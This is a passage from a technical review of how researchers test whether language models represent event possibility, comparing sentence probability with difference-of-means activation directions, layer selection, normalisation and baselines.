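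The paper's text describes 35 base models, 154 English pairs and 57 Mandarin pairs. But its appendix lists 40 models, 25 of which were also tested in Mandarin, and the scores there imply 155 English pairs and 58 Mandarin pairs. The table below shows the appendix's English scores averaged over the 40 models. The example endings complete the sentence "The cure for the disease was discovered by the".

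| Possible ending | Impossible ending | More closely related to the context | Mean accuracy | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| doctor (typical) | stamp | possible ending | 99% | 95–100% |
| doctor (typical) | medication | about equal | 93% | 86–98% |
| patient (atypical) | stamp | possible ending | 95% | 87–99% |
| patient (atypical) | medication | about equal | 75% | 69–79% |
| guest (atypical) | stamp | about equal | 78% | 68–85% |
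| guest (atypical) | medication | impossible ending | 32% | 17–43% |

The "doctor" rows come from the first experiment, which compared typical events with everything else. Models also gave typical events a higher probability than atypical but possible ones, averaging 83% accuracy when the atypical ending was related to the context ("patient") and 98% when it was not ("guest"). The other rows come from the second experiment, which compared atypical events with impossible ones. The sentences about the explorer and the brake belong in the last row, where every model scored below 50%, from 17% for Gemma-2-9B to 43% for BLOOM 1.7B. Larger models were not reliably better.

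The Mandarin results were similar for the corresponding comparison, averaging 34% and ranging from 22% to exactly 50%. But the Mandarin models averaged only 55% when *both* verbs were unrelated to the context, against 78% in English, so association can't fully explain the Mandarin results. Some of the labels may be wrong. For example, a student can hang a maths problem only if the problem is a sheet of paper. The study that supplied the sentences did not report plausibility ratings for them.

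In the third experiment, Michaelov and colleagues used a regression to separate the influences on the English results. Models were more often correct when the possible word was more related to its context, more typical or more frequent, and less often correct when the impossible word had these properties. Each effect remained after accounting for the others. Frequency improved the fit of the regression more than either relatedness or typicality, so some of the failures in the last row could have occurred because the impossible word was more common than the possible one.

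A perfect score may also be the wrong standard for these pairs. People rated the impossible sentences as significantly less plausible than the possible ones, but Michaelov and colleagues report no human accuracy on individual pairs, and the sentences are strange enough that a person choosing quickly might get some wrong. Scores *below* chance are much harder to explain away, because a model whose probabilities were insensitive to the difference would score about 50%.

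### How both results can be true

A simple additive model shows how probability can separate the categories on average and still fail on pairs like the explorer and the brake. Suppose that the difference in log-probability between the possible and the impossible sentence of a pair is

$$\Delta = a + b\,(r^{+} - r^{-}) + e,$$

where $a$ is the contribution of possibility, $r^{+}$ and $r^{-}$ are how closely the two endings are related to the context, $b$ is the strength of that influence, and $e$ covers everything else, including frequency. The pair is correct when $\Delta$ is above zero.

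When the endings are about equally related, the middle term is near zero and a positive $a$ makes most pairs correct, which fits the English averages of 75% and 78%. When the possible ending is more closely related, the middle term is positive and accuracy rises to 95%. In the last row, the impossible ending is more closely related, so the middle term is negative. Together with $e$, it outweighs $a$ in about two thirds of the pairs.

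Hu and colleagues did not choose endings so that association would favour the impossible event. Their averages can therefore rise in the expected order even if many individual pairs would fail when association did favour it. The two studies also test different kinds of impossibility, since Michaelov and colleagues' impossible sentences violate animacy restrictions and Hu and colleagues' violate physics.

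The term $a$ may not represent possibility itself either. In every row of the English table, the possible event is also more plausible on average, even when both are strange. Sentence probability could produce all of these results if it reflected only plausibility and association, with no boundary between what can happen and what can't.

### What a direction has to beat

Projections onto a direction should put more pairs in the right order than sentence probability does, in the same model and on the same pairs. Pairs like the teacher and the laptop leave little room for improvement, because probability already orders more than 90% of them correctly. Pairs like the explorer and the brake are a much better test, but probability orders only 32% of them correctly, so even a random direction would beat it by scoring about 50%. A direction therefore has to beat chance as well as probability. With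 155 pairs, the standard error of a score at chance is about 4 percentage points, so a score in the low fifties would be very weak evidence that a direction does better than chance.

A high score on those pairs would not be enough by itself. A direction that simply ranked unrelated words above related ones would get nearly all of them right, placing the explorer above the brake and the guest above the medication, but it would also wrongly place the stamp above the doctor. The same direction, with the same sign, must therefore succeed both when association favours the possible sentence and when it favours the impossible one.

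The comparison puts sentence probability at a disadvantage because researchers use labelled sentences to derive a direction but leave the probabilities unadjusted. A stricter baseline would use the same labelled sentences to correct the probabilities for word frequency and association. Lepori and colleagues compare their directions with raw sentence probability, with random directions, and with the main directions along which activations vary in ordinary text, but not with corrected probabilities. Part of a direction's advantage over raw probability might therefore come from removing the influence of common words and familiar topics.

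## Extracting a direction and choosing the layer

Lepori and colleagues find their directions by subtracting activations, without training a classifier, a method borrowed from work on controlling chatbots. In *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (2023), Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues made two copies of each multiple-choice question. One copy ended with the letter of an answer that showed some behaviour, such as refusing a request, and the other with the letter of the opposite answer. They subtracted the activations at the opposite answer's letter from those at the first, averaged the differences over all the questions, and added the resulting vector to the model's activations while it wrote, to make the behaviour more common. An earlier technique used a single pair of prompts, which gives a noisier vector.

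The subtracting and averaging make up a method called difference of means, and this is the part that Lepori and colleagues need for classifying sentences. To separate probable events from impossible ones, they take these steps:

1. Run the model on the probable sentence of a pair, such as "Someone chilled a drink using ice.", and record the activation at the final full stop.
2. Run the model separately on the impossible sentence, which ends in "fire", and record the activation at the same place and layer.
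3. Subtract the impossible sentence's activation from the probable one's.
4. Do the same for all 70 pairs and average the differences.

If $h_l(x)$ is the activation at the final full stop of sentence $x$ after layer $l$, and $x_i^{+}$ and $x_i^{-}$ are the two sentences of the $i$-th pair, the result is

$$\bar{v}_l = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[h_l(x_i^{+}) - h_l(x_i^{-})\right].$$

This is the modal difference vector for those two categories. Four categories form six pairs, so each model has six such vectors.

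The study covers 11 open-weight models, since the method needs access to activations. They are GPT-2 Small, Medium, Large and XL; Llama 3.2 with 1 and 3 billion parameters; OLMo 2 with 1, 7 and 13 billion; and Gemma 2 with 2 and 9 billion.

Rearranging the sum shows that $\bar{v}_l$ is also the mean activation of the probable sentences minus the mean activation of the impossible ones. Shuffling the pairs, for example by subtracting the sentence about chilling a drink with fire from one about baking a cake, therefore leaves the vector unchanged. Pairing still matters because it ensures that both categories contain the same openings, so that topics such as drinks and cakes cancel out of the average.

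At any one layer, the six vectors are not independent, because four category means have only three independent differences between them. For example, the vector from impossible to improbable plus the vector from improbable to probable equals the vector from impossible to probable. These sums are no longer exact when the vectors come from different layers, as they can in this study.

To classify a new pair, Lepori and colleagues project both activations onto the vector. The pair counts as correct if

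$$h_l(x^{+}) \cdot \bar{v}_l > h_l(x^{-}) \cdot \bar{v}_l.$$

The rule needs no threshold, because anything that adds the same amount to both projections cancels. This makes it directly comparable with the test that ranks two sentences by their probabilities. But because the rule only ranks sentences, it would still place one above the other if both were ordinary.

### A worked example

Suppose that activations had only two entries and that there were three pairs of probable and impossible sentences, with the differences $(2, 1)$, $(2, 0)$ and $(2, 2)$. Their average is

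$$\bar{v} = \left(\frac{2+2+2}{3}, \frac{1+0+2}{3}\right) = (2, 1).$$

The first entry is the same in every pair, as we would expect if it came from the modal category. The second entry varies, so part of it must come from the particular words. With only three pairs, the second entry's average of 1 could easily be due to chance.

In a new pair, the probable sentence has the activation $(1, 3)$ and the impossible one has $(0, 4)$. The projections are $2 \cdot 1 + 1 \cdot 3 = 5$ and $2 \cdot 0 + 1 \cdot 4 = 4$. The probable sentence has the higher projection, so the direction ranks the pair correctly.

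Suppose instead that the impossible sentence's activation points the same way but is 1.5 times as long, at $(0, 6)$. Its projection rises to 6, which is above 5, so the verdict is now wrong. Dividing each activation by its own length fixes this. The length of $(1, 3)$ is $\sqrt{10}$, or about 3.16, so its projection becomes $5/3.16 \approx 1.58$. The length of $(0, 6)$ is 6, so its projection becomes 1, which is below 1.58.

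The verdict changed because a dot product depends on length as well as direction:

$$h \cdot v = \lVert h \rVert \, \lVert v \rVert \cos\theta.$$

Here $\theta$ is the angle between the two vectors. The probable sentence's activation is at 45° to $\bar{v}$ and the impossible one's is at about 63°, regardless of their lengths. But a long activation can have the larger projection even if its angle to $\bar{v}$ is larger.

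### When length dominates

In real models, activations can differ much more in length than in direction. In the first version of *When Language Describes the Impossible*, Lee (2026) recorded activations from Google's Gemma 3 4B while it classified 85 statements as coherent, contradictory, paradoxical or underdetermined. The statements came from 17 philosophical and linguistic cases, such as the square circle and "This sentence is false." Lee then applied principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which the activations vary most.

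At layer 12, the first component accounted for 92.2% of the variance. Its correlation with the length of the activation was 0.99995, so it measured almost only length. After Lee scaled every activation to unit length, the first component accounted for only 26.1%. A plot of the original activations would mostly show which activations are long, and a reader could easily mistake the pattern for a grouping by meaning.

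The activations at layer 12 did contain information about coherence, but the direction with the most variance was not the one that carried it. A linear classifier that adjusted each entry to a common scale reached a balanced accuracy of 0.69 at that layer. Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracies on coherent and incoherent statements, and guessing gives 0.5. The problem also depended on the layer. The first two components together accounted for 94.3% of the variance at layer 12 but 52.4% at layer 33.

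Lepori and colleagues' stated decision rule uses ordinary dot products, so in principle it is open to the same problem. The problem is probably less severe for them because they compare activations at the final full stops of two nearly identical sentences, whereas Lee's statements vary widely in wording. One of their baselines also partly checks for it by classifying pairs using the main components of activations from ordinary text, which could include a component that mostly reflects activation length. A more direct check would be to repeat the classification with unit-length activations, or to count how many pairs activation length alone puts in the right order.

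Each pair also influences $\bar{v}$ in proportion to the length of its difference vector, so a few unusual sentences could set the direction of $\bar{v}$. Scaling each difference to unit length before averaging would give every pair equal weight.

However, scaling discards length, which sometimes carries information. *How Context Shapes Truth* (Adarsh, Maistro and Lioma, 2026) separately measured how supporting text changed the angle and length of the difference between "true" and "false" activations. Supporting text generally made the difference longer. Relevant and irrelevant texts differed mainly in how much they changed its angle in the larger models, and its length in the smaller ones. Scaling would have hidden the effect on length.

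### Choosing the layer

Each layer gives a different candidate vector, and the smallest GPT-2 has 12 layers while the largest has 48. Lepori and colleagues choose the layer by five-fold cross-validation, separately for each model and each pair of categories. They divide the sentence pairs into five groups, compute each layer's vector from four of the groups, and test it on the fifth. They repeat this until each group has been the test group once, then pick the layer with the highest accuracy.

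With 70 pairs, accuracy can only change in steps of about 1.4 percentage points, so ties between layers are likely. Ties are broken by taking the median of the tied layers, so if layers 14, 15, 16, 20 and 21 tied, layer 16 would be chosen. The vector at that layer is then recomputed from all 70 pairs to reduce noise.

Other researchers choose the layer differently. Panickssery and colleagues wanted to change the model's behaviour, so they tried every layer and looked for the one where adding or subtracting the vector had the largest effect on held-out questions. This was layer 13 in the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 and usually layer 14 or 15 in the 13-billion-parameter version. Li and Kim always used the final layer in their study of grammaticality. This avoids having to select a layer, but it could miss a property that is clearest in an earlier one. Adarsh and colleagues, for example, found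 that classifiers for truth were often most accurate in the middle layers.

Trying many layers and reporting the best one inflates the reported accuracy. If a direction were no better than chance at all 48 layers of GPT-2 XL, its accuracy on 70 pairs would still vary around 50% with a standard error of about 6 percentage points, and the best of 48 independent scores would average about 63%. Neighbouring layers have similar activations, so their scores are not independent and the inflation is smaller than this. The inflation also shrinks as accuracy approaches 100%.

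Lepori and colleagues avoid this problem when they test on new kinds of sentences, because they do not use those sentences to choose the layer. The problem remains in their comparisons of model sizes and stages of training, where they report the best layer's cross-validated accuracy on the source set itself. This slightly favours models with more layers, such as GPT-2 XL, which has three times as many as the similarly sized Llama-3.2-1B.

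Lee corrects for having searched across layers. Layer 18 separated coherent from incoherent statements best, with a balanced accuracy of 0.79. Lee shuffled the labels 1,999 times and refitted the classifier each time to see how often it would do as well by chance. The p-value was 0.0005, the lowest possible with that many shuffles. Lee then applied a Bonferroni correction, multiplying the p-value by 35 (for the 34 layers and the initial embeddings) to get 0.0175. This correction is conservative when neighbouring layers give similar results. A less conservative method would be to repeat the entire search in every shuffle and compare the best layer's accuracy on the real labels with the best accuracy from each shuffle.

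To guard against chance results, Li and Kim compare each direction with null directions, which they derive in the same way from shuffled labels, and adjust the p-values for the number of tests. They also require an average advantage of at least 5 percentage points over the null. To set this threshold, they derived directions from the word *before* a sentence becomes ungrammatical, where there is no difference in grammaticality to detect. The advantage of these directions ranged from −2.6 to 1.7 points. This minimum is sensible because each comparison uses 100 random samples from the same sentences, and the samples overlap so heavily that even a trivial difference can look statistically significant.

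For minimal pairs, the equivalent of shuffling labels would be to swap the two sentences in a random half of the pairs, which flips the sign of those differences before averaging. Lepori and colleagues instead use random vectors and select the best layer for them by the same cross-validation. This control measures how well a search over layers can do by luck, but not how well a vector derived from meaningless labels would do.

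### Keeping related sentences together

Cross-validation can also mislead if near-copies of a sentence fall on both sides of the split. Lee wrote each of the 17 cases in five forms: the original, three transformations and a coherent control. A classifier trained on one wording of the liar paradox could classify another wording correctly just by recognising the topic. Lee therefore keeps all five forms of a case in the same group.

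The source set of drinks and cakes mostly avoids this problem, because each item supplies only one pair for any two categories. Pooling the six comparisons would bring the problem back, because the "ice" sentence appears in three of them and a careless split could put it in both the training and test data.

Many of the inconceivable endings in the source set are noises made with the mouth. However the set is split, every training group is likely to contain some of these, so cross-validation would not expose a direction that partly reflected them. The same problem applies to any other resemblance that runs through the whole set.

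### Why the full stop?

The best evidence for taking activations at the full stop comes from an experiment on truth. Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, had LLaMA-2-13B label the statement "The city of Chicago is in Canada" as true or false. They then ran the same prompt with "Toronto" in place of "Chicago", which makes the statement true. They copied activations from the Toronto run into the Chicago run, one token and one layer at a time, and measured how far the model's answer moved towards "true".

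Copying had a clear effect in three places: at the name of the city, at the end of the statement (its last word and the punctuation), and at the end of the prompt. The activations at the name probably identify the city, and those at the end of the prompt encode the answer the model is about to give. A judgement about the whole statement is therefore most likely to be found at the end of the statement. For this model, Marks and Tegmark used the activation at the punctuation mark at layer 15.

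They also tried using the activations at the last word of the statement. The main components then sometimes reflected the word itself, so statements ending in "China" clustered together whether they were true or false. The risk would be greater in the drink sentences because they differ only in their last word, while the full stop is the same token in all of them.

Li and Kim correct for the influence of particular words differently. They take activations at the final punctuation and at the word where a sentence becomes ungrammatical, and subtract from each activation the average for that token. This suits grammar, where the same word can occur in both grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. It would work badly for the modal source set. If "yawn" occurs only in inconceivable sentences, its average activation includes whatever marks those sentences as inconceivable, so subtracting it would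 remove what the researcher is looking for.

A third possibility is to take the activation at the end of a prompt that asks for a response, as both Lee and Adarsh et al. do. Attention can bring information from the entire prompt to that position, and the model has not yet written anything that could affect it. However, the activation may mostly reflect the answer the model is about to give. In Lee's study, classifiers at this position predicted the model's own verdict with a balanced accuracy of up to 0.92, compared with 0.79 for the correct label. The 0.92 is unstable because the model called only 12 of the 85 statements coherent.

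With a bare sentence ending in a full stop, the model has no question to answer, so its representation of possibility isn't mixed with preparation for an answer. Like sentence probability, this method also works on base models. However, the supporting evidence concerns truth and comes from a single family of models. Marks and Tegmark note that the largest of those models gathered information at the punctuation in a more context-dependent way. Poor results at the full stop could therefore mean that a model stores the information elsewhere.

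### Difference of means or logistic regression?

Researchers more often find directions with logistic regression, which adjusts a vector $w$ and an offset $b$ until $\sigma(w \cdot h + b)$ matches the labels as closely as possible. The function $\sigma$ turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Two categories supply only 140 sentences, which is too few for this method because even the smallest GPT-2 has activations with 768 entries. Some linear classifier can almost always separate the activations perfectly, even if the labels are random. Many different vectors then fit equally well, and which one the method returns depends on its settings. Difference of means gives only one answer and has no settings to adjust.

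Marks and Tegmark give another reason to prefer it. Suppose that possibility moves an activation by $(2, 0)$, while changes of topic move it back and forth along $(1, 1)$. If both categories cover the same topics, the difference of means is $(2, 0)$, which is correct. Logistic regression would instead tend towards $(1, -1)$, because topic has no effect on a projection onto that direction:

$$(1, 1) \cdot (1, -1) = 1 - 1 = 0.$$

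This classifies sentences better, but it isn't the direction in which activations change with possibility. The difference matters when interpreting the direction or adding it to a model's activations.

Marks and Tegmark also describe a way to get the better classification while keeping the difference of means, $\theta$, as the candidate direction. They classify by projecting activations onto $\Sigma^{-1}\theta$, where the covariance matrix $\Sigma$ measures how activations vary within each class. With unlimited data and the same covariance in both classes, this gives the same direction as logistic regression. They apply the correction only when the test statements are of the same kind as the training statements, since the covariance may not carry over to other kinds. Minimal pairs make the correction less necessary, because the topic largely cancels in the difference of means.

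*The Geometry of Truth* reports similar accuracy for the two methods on new kinds of statements in the 13- and 70-billion-parameter models, though difference of means did worse in the 7-billion one. The methods differed much more when Marks and Tegmark shifted activations along the directions to change the model's verdicts. They scored the effect from 0, for no change, to 1, for treating false statements as confidently true as real truths, or the reverse. With directions from statements about cities, the scores were:

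| Model and method | False to true | True to false |
|---|---|---|
| 13 billion, logistic regression | 0.13 | 0.19 |
| 13 billion, difference of means | 0.77 | 0.90 |
| 70 billion, logistic regression | 0.55 | 0.99 |
| 70 billion, difference of means | 0.58 | 0.89 |

Difference of means has a large advantage over logistic regression in the smaller model, but that advantage nearly disappears in the larger one, where logistic regression does better in one direction. Difference of means is a sound default, but these results don't show that it always finds the direction a model relies on.

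Another common choice is a linear support vector machine, which finds the boundary with the widest gap between the two classes. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) groups it with difference of means, as methods that use the geometry of the activations, and contrasts both with logistic regression, which fits the labels. But when a boundary can separate the classes perfectly, logistic regression also tends towards the one with the widest gap, so its result can be much closer to the support vector machine's than to the difference of means.

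### Removing what ordinary sentences share

An optional extra step removes irrelevant variation before the subtraction. Du and Hu (2026), in *Recognition–Refusal Misalignment in LLMs*, used it to detect mathematics and programming questions that have no valid answer, such as the value of cot(−540°). They found the 100 main components of variation among *answerable* questions, $u_1$ to $u_{100}$, and subtracted each activation's projections onto them:

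$$R(h) = h - \sum_{j=1}^{100} (h \cdot u_j)\,u_j.$$

They then took the difference of means of what remained. The reasoning is that answerable questions differ from one another in topic and phrasing but not in whether they have an answer, so the directions along which they vary most are mostly irrelevant to answerability.

Du and Hu measured success by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen unanswerable question scores higher than a randomly chosen answerable one. AUC averaged 0.939 with the extra step and 0.907 without it, and the step helped in 19 of 22 combinations of model and subject. A support vector machine using the full activations was competitive in three of the four cases they examined. The full activations therefore also contain the information, and the extra step mainly helps a simple method find it.

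The equivalent for modal categories would be to remove the main variation among probable sentences. The source set has only 70 of these, too few to define 100 components, so a researcher would need a larger collection of ordinary sentences. The benefit might be smaller, since minimal pairs already cancel much of this variation. Removing it could also discard some of the signal. Ordinary events vary in how commonplace they are, and if that variation lies along one of the removed components, the vector separating probable from improbable events would be weaker.

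### Features from a sparse autoencoder

Difference of means starts from the researcher's categories. A sparse autoencoder starts from the activations alone. It is a separate network that learns to rebuild each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary:

$$h \approx b + z_1 f_1 + z_2 f_2 + \dots + z_m f_m.$$

The dictionary's directions $f_j$ are usually called features, $b$ is a fixed offset, and most of the weights $z_j$ are zero for any given activation. Because the features don't depend on anyone's labels, they could reveal that a model divides events differently from the four modal categories, for example by separating violations of physics from violations of biology. Researchers can also look up which other texts activate a feature to help work out what it responds to. The main practical obstacle is that someone must first train an autoencoder for the right model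 and layer.

Lee applied an existing autoencoder with 16,384 features to the layer-12 activations of Gemma 3 4B. On average, about 11 features were active per prompt. For each of the four labels, Lee picked two candidate features whose average activity was highest for that label. One candidate for paradox, feature 753, was active on only three of the 32 paradoxes (9%) and on no other prompts.

With thousands of features and 85 prompts, some features will match a label by chance. Lee used the same prompts to choose the features and to display their activity, and calls them candidates rather than detectors of paradox. A fair test would need new statements and a control for the length of the activation, which correlated strongly with the activity of several candidates, with correlations as high as 0.91.

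## Testing the direction on new kinds of sentences

Lepori and colleagues derive their directions from sentences about chilled drinks and baked cakes, then apply them to sentences that other researchers wrote for other purposes. They use only the first set to compute each direction and choose its layer, so neither is fitted to the new sentences.

A high score within the source set would be much weaker evidence, even with cross-validation. Averaging over the source pairs leaves $v = m + c$, the modal contribution plus that of anything else that changes in every pair, such as concreteness. The activations in another pair from the same set differ by $m + c + e$, where $e$ comes from its particular words, so the difference between its two projections is

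$$(m + c + e) \cdot (m + c) = \lVert m + c \rVert^2 + e \cdot (m + c).$$

The first term is positive even if $m$ is zero, so a direction that contained nothing about modality could still order nearly every source pair correctly. In a new kind of sentence, other properties change along with the category. If these are unrelated to $c$, then $c$ no longer helps order the pairs, and accuracy should stay near 50% unless the modal part carries over.

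Transfer can also fail even when the direction contains the modal category. Suppose the source pairs have a modal difference $m = (1, 0)$ and a concreteness difference $c = (0, 3)$, so $v = (1, 3)$. A typical source pair then has a projection difference of $1 + 9 = 10$, nine tenths of which comes from $c$. A new pair with the same modal difference but a slight change in concreteness the other way, $(1, -1)$, has a projection difference of $1 - 3 = -2$, so the direction orders the pair incorrectly. Poor transfer therefore doesn't show that the model lacks a general direction, although good transfer is evidence that it has one.

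### Three baselines

The first baseline is sentence probability, and the second uses the principal components of ordinary text. Lepori and colleagues run each model on the validation part of WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles, and record the activation at the last token of each sentence. They compute the first three principal components of these activations at every layer, then use cross-validation on the source set to choose the component that best separates each pair of categories. If one of these components did as well as a modal difference vector, there would be little reason to think the vector captured more than one of the main ways in which ordinary sentences differ.

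For the third baseline, they put random vectors through the same selection. Any luck on the source pairs should run out on new sentences.

The sentence probability baseline does not use the category labels, and the other two baselines use them only to choose from a fixed set of candidates. For principal components in GPT-2 XL, there are 144 candidates, three for each of 48 layers. The labelled pairs determine the direction of a modal difference vector, which can point anywhere in the space. This flexibility could explain some of its advantage over the baselines.

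### Five comparisons in the larger models

Five of the 11 models have at least 2 billion parameters. On average across these models and the new sets, modal difference vectors matched or beat sentence probability in every comparison the sets allow, sometimes by a wide margin. They also beat the principal components and random vectors.

Some comparisons have more evidence than others. The table shows which sets can supply new pairs for each direction, given Lepori and colleagues' labels.

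| Direction | Source example | Sets with new pairs | New example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probable–improbable | ice / snow | Goulding, Vega-Mendoza, Kauf | awake for 5 hours / 5 days |
| Probable–impossible | ice / fire | Goulding | awake for 5 hours / 5 years |
| Improbable–impossible | snow / fire | Goulding | awake for 5 days / 5 years |
| Probable–inconceivable | ice / yesterday | Vega-Mendoza, Kauf | teacher buys laptop / laptop buys teacher |
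| Improbable–inconceivable | snow / yesterday | Vega-Mendoza | prescription written by guard / by pill |
| Impossible–inconceivable | fire / yesterday | none | none |

Both comparisons that involve impossible events use only the Goulding set, which has 78 events. If these divide evenly into groups of three, each comparison has 26 pairs. A score of 85% would then mean 22 correct pairs, with a standard error of about 7 percentage points. Averaging over five models does little to reduce this uncertainty because all five process the same sentences.

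Brown University reports that the vectors distinguish even the most similar categories, such as improbable and impossible events, with roughly 85% accuracy. Its article doesn't specify whether this was measured on the source set or on new sentences. On the source set, 85% would be about 60 of 70 pairs, all built to the same design. The same accuracy would be more impressive on the Goulding set, because a direction learned from violations of physics would also be sorting events that are impossible for biological reasons.

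A perfect score may be unattainable on some of these pairs. A direction would be marked wrong if it ranked staying awake for 5 days no higher than staying awake for 5 years, although nearly half of the adults in the Goulding study said that staying awake for 5 days was impossible too.

### Swapped roles and misleading associations

An average over several sets can hide failures on the hardest pairs, so Lepori and colleagues report two difficult kinds of pair separately for the larger models. The first kind exchanges roles, as with the teacher and the laptop. The second uses the misleading associations from Vega-Mendoza and colleagues, such as scientific research funded by a traveller (improbable) or by a microscope (inconceivable).

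| Method | Same words, roles exchanged | Misleading association |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence probability | succeeds | fails |
| Principal components | fail | succeed |
| Modal difference vectors | succeed | succeed |

Sentence probability does well on the exchanged roles because both sentences in each pair use the same words, so differences in word frequency mostly cancel. It fails on the examples with the traveller and the microscope because models give the associated word a higher probability, a problem Michaelov and colleagues had already identified.

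The principal components have the opposite pattern, and Lepori and colleagues don't explain it. One possible explanation is that the chosen component tracks whether the last noun is animate. Every possible ending in the Vega-Mendoza set is a person and every inconceivable ending is a thing, so such a component would sort those pairs almost perfectly. It would get "The teacher bought the laptop" wrong, because that sensible sentence ends with a thing. It would get the passive versions right, so it would score about 50% on an equal mixture of active and passive sentences. A component that ranked unrelated words above related ones would also succeed on misleading associations and be of little use for exchanged roles.

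Modal difference vectors succeed on both kinds of pair. This is the study's best evidence that they capture more than simple cues, because neither the animacy of the last noun nor its association with the context can explain both results.

There is a gap in this argument, however, because the two kinds of pair call for two different vectors. The teacher and the laptop test the probable–inconceivable direction, while the traveller and the microscope test the improbable–inconceivable one. In principle, each could depend on a different shortcut. This isn't very likely, since both vectors come from the same 70 inconceivable sentences. At any one layer, they differ by exactly the probable–improbable vector:

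$$v_{\text{prob–inc}} - v_{\text{improb–inc}} = v_{\text{prob–improb}}.$$

If that vector is short compared with the other two, those two point in nearly the same direction. But they can come from different layers, so the only way to find out whether a single vector works for both kinds of pair is to test it on both.

A direction could pass even that test by using a less crude shortcut. It might only reflect that laptops seldom buy things and microscopes seldom fund things, like Kauf and colleagues' co-occurrence program, which ordered 90% of the laptop pairs correctly. Whether it detects nonsense or only unusual combinations depends on how well it distinguishes nonsense from combinations that are equally rare but make sense.

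### Models below 2 billion parameters

The other six models, four of them versions of GPT-2, gave mixed results. Their modal difference vectors were less accurate than those of the larger models in every comparison. For probable and inconceivable sentences, sentence probability did better than the vectors.

Lepori and colleagues conclude that these models have no single direction that reliably covers violations of both animacy and concreteness. On this interpretation, a small model represents "baking a cake inside a sigh" and "a laptop buying a teacher" as different kinds of error, or represents one of them poorly.

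The experiment supports only the conclusion that the direction *derived from sighs and yawns* carries over badly to laptops. A different direction might work for both. In the earlier two-dimensional example, $(1, 0)$ would have ordered all the pairs correctly, but averaging over the source set produced $(1, 3)$. To show that no shared direction exists, researchers would have to fit one to a mixture of both kinds of violation and find that it still failed on new pairs of at least one kind. There is reason for caution here because Kauf and colleagues' classifiers handled passive sentences well only after training on both constructions.

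In a closely parallel experiment on truth, *Probing the Geometry of Truth* fitted probes to plain statements on six topics and applied them to negated statements on the same topics. The negated statements required the same factual knowledge, and only the syntax and the correct answer changed. The threshold for success was lenient, since any AUC above 0.5 counted. The probes failed on all six topics in Llama-2-7B, succeeded on four in Llama-3.1-8B, and succeeded on all six in Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. The choice of probe made little difference in the more capable models, which suggests that how far a direction generalises depends largely on the model.

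### The direction nobody has tested

The sixth direction, which separates impossible from inconceivable events, has only ever sorted source pairs. It might seem that the other results vouch for it. The probable–impossible and probable–inconceivable directions both transfer, and at any one layer the untested direction is simply the difference between them:

$$v_{\text{imposs–inc}} = v_{\text{prob–inc}} - v_{\text{prob–imposs}}.$$

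But suppose that both directions on the right succeed because they share a component for general oddness. The subtraction cancels that component and leaves only whatever distinguishes the inconceivable source sentences from the impossible ones. In that set, this could easily be whether the nouns are abstract or concrete. Two directions can therefore transfer perfectly while their difference transfers no better than chance.

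The five successful comparisons are compatible with separate features for separate modal distinctions, but also with one graded feature that the six vectors approximate in slightly different ways. A single scale of plausibility, running from probable through improbable and impossible to inconceivable, would order all five kinds of pair correctly. It would be least reliable on the untested pairs, impossible versus inconceivable, because people rate those events as almost equally unlikely.

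Researchers could use the existing sentences to test whether a single scale explains the results, by applying each direction to the comparisons it was not made for. If the probable–improbable direction ranked improbable events above impossible ones as accurately as the direction made for that comparison, a single scale would be the simpler explanation.

Testing the untested direction requires new sentences whose category can't be predicted from their concreteness. One design, suggested by the Goulding set, changes only the unit of measurement. Staying awake for five years is impossible, while staying awake for five kilograms makes no sense. Another design swaps the roles of two nouns. "The teacher ate the school" violates physics and biology, and "The school ate the teacher" also breaks the requirement that an eater be animate. Some researchers would call both sentences impossible, so the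 dispute about labels would also affect this second design.

### Ranking two sentences or labelling one

All of these scores come from choosing between two sentences, which is easier than labeling a single sentence as impossible. An accuracy of 85% therefore does not mean that the direction can label single sentences with 85% accuracy.

Suppose that two pairs have the following projections:

| Pair | Possible sentence | Impossible sentence |
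|---|---|---|
| Drinks | 5 | 4 |
| Cakes | 3 | 2 |

The direction ranks both pairs correctly, for an accuracy of 100%. Labeling all four sentences correctly one at a time would require a threshold with every possible sentence above it and every impossible one below. No such threshold exists, because the impossible sentence about drinks (4) is above the possible sentence about cakes (3). The best threshold labels three of the four sentences correctly.

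The gap arises because minimal pairs cancel the influence of topic and construction, but someone checking a single sentence from a chatbot has no matching sentence to subtract.

### What the wording gives away

Lepori and colleagues do not include a classifier that uses only the words of the sentences. Research on truth probes shows how much difference such a baseline can make. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, proposes judging every probe score against a floor and a ceiling. The floor is the score that a classifier can reach from a simple description of the input, such as the words and letter sequences it contains. The ceiling is the best score that the full input allows. If $S$ is the probe's score, $F$ the floor and $C$ the ceiling, then the share of the available range that the probe recovers is

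$$U = \frac{S - F}{C - F}.$$

For example, with a ceiling of 100%, a score of 85% is 70% of the way from floor to ceiling if the floor is 50%, but only 25% of the way if the floor is 80%.

Garg tested a classifier that used only words and letter sequences on the datasets from Marks and Tegmark's work on truth probes. It did little better than chance on most of them, but scored 0.97 to 0.99 on the two sets of statements about which of two numbers is larger or smaller. Even a perfect probe would show very little on those two sets, because the wording alone is almost enough to predict the answer.

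The results were very different when Garg fitted the wording classifier to the two number sets and tested it on a new topic, English statements about what Spanish words mean. The classifier scored 0.49, no better than guessing, while the published probes scored 0.97, closing 94% of the gap between the classifier's score and a perfect one. The probes' score is strong evidence here because the wording of the number sets doesn't help with the Spanish statements. Within the number sets, the same score would have meant almost nothing.

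The evidence for some published probes is weaker. Some researchers have reported reading a user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status from a chatbot's activations, with accuracies of 0.94 to 0.98. A classifier that used only the text of the conversations scored 0.92 to 0.98. The conversations were role-plays written to reveal those attributes, so we can't tell from the scores whether the model represents them.

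Letter sequences would probably be too weak a baseline for modal sentences. The drink sentences share few words with the sentences about prescriptions and laptops, so a classifier trained on letter sequences from the drink sentences would do badly on the others simply because the words differ. Word vectors would be a stronger baseline because they summarise the texts in which each word appears, and can therefore reflect whether a noun is animate or concrete. Garg recommends a series of increasingly informative baselines when no single one is the obvious choice. Here, the series might start with the last noun, then add the verb, and then add which noun fills which role.

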